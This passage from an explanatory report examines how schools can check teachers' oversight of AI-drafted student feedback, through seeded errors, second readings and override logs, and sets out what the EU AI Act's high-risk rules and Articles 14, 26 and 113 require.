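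Seeded errors show only whether teachers catch the kinds of error the auditor thought to plant. A teacher may catch every invented quotation but never notice that the AI gives the whole class the same advice. Teachers should know that the school runs such tests, but knowing this may make them more careful than usual.

In a second reading, another teacher checks a random sample of drafts for the AI's real errors, ideally without seeing the AI's judgment or the first teacher's decision, since either could influence them. The sample must include drafts the first teacher left alone, because checking only edited drafts would not show what that teacher missed. As with Leila's paragraph, the second reader needs the student's earlier work to judge the decision fairly.

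Disagreement between readers doesn't prove that either is wrong. In the hiring experiment, two evaluators graded some of the same applications without AI or before seeing its grades. They gave the same grade to only 44% of answers, though they were within one point on about 86%. A department would need a third person or a discussion to settle important differences, so this method takes a lot of staff time. Serious faults may also be too rare for a small sample to measure accurately. If two of 50 comments have serious faults, the estimated rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

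Tracking override rates takes almost no work once the software keeps a log. The rates can reveal that a teacher hasn't changed any of 500 drafts, or that edits dropped suddenly after the school switched models, but not whether the teacher has become careless or the drafts have improved.

A rise in overrides can have several causes, as the hiring experiment shows. When evaluators initially disagreed with GPT-4 about answers that didn't appear to be AI-written, they kept a grade different from GPT-4's about 71% of the time in the first third of their applications, and about 12 percentage points more often in the last third. They might have learned when GPT-4 was too generous, lost trust in it, or become tired of reconsidering their grades. A log of overrides would look the same in each case. Setting a target for overrides would make the log even less informative, because a teacher can meet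 the target by rewording sound comments.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act treats some educational systems as high-risk. Annex III, quoted in a presentation published by Media and Learning (2026), lists among them systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", including when those outcomes steer a student's learning.

Whether a tool that drafts comments counts as high-risk depends on how the school uses it. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, the high-risk uses include AI grading and feedback on assignments that count toward a final evaluation, and an assistant whose progress reports inform a teacher's grades. A pronunciation tool that helps students but plays no part in grading is not high-risk. A tool that drafts comments on an ungraded first draft falls between these examples, especially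 if the teacher later grades the revision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were issued for consultation, so the final guidelines may classify these uses differently.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act makes suppliers of high-risk systems partly responsible for the design of the review step, because it requires them to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it.

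Schools also have duties under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A teacher who has to return 120 essays by morning may not have enough support to read every AI draft, even with the authority to override them all.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require empty comment boxes. It requires two people to verify a result only for certain biometric identification systems, not for grading. Awareness of automation bias may not help much on its own, since the Greek teachers deferred to harsh AI scores even though they were, on average, wary of AI grading.

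*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognize automation bias. Checking whether teachers catch errors planted in the AI drafts could provide better evidence than a record that they completed a training course, though someone would still have to decide what catch rate is good enough.

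These duties don't apply until December 2, 2027, under the revised *Article 113*. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them for education and the other uses in Annex III. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026.
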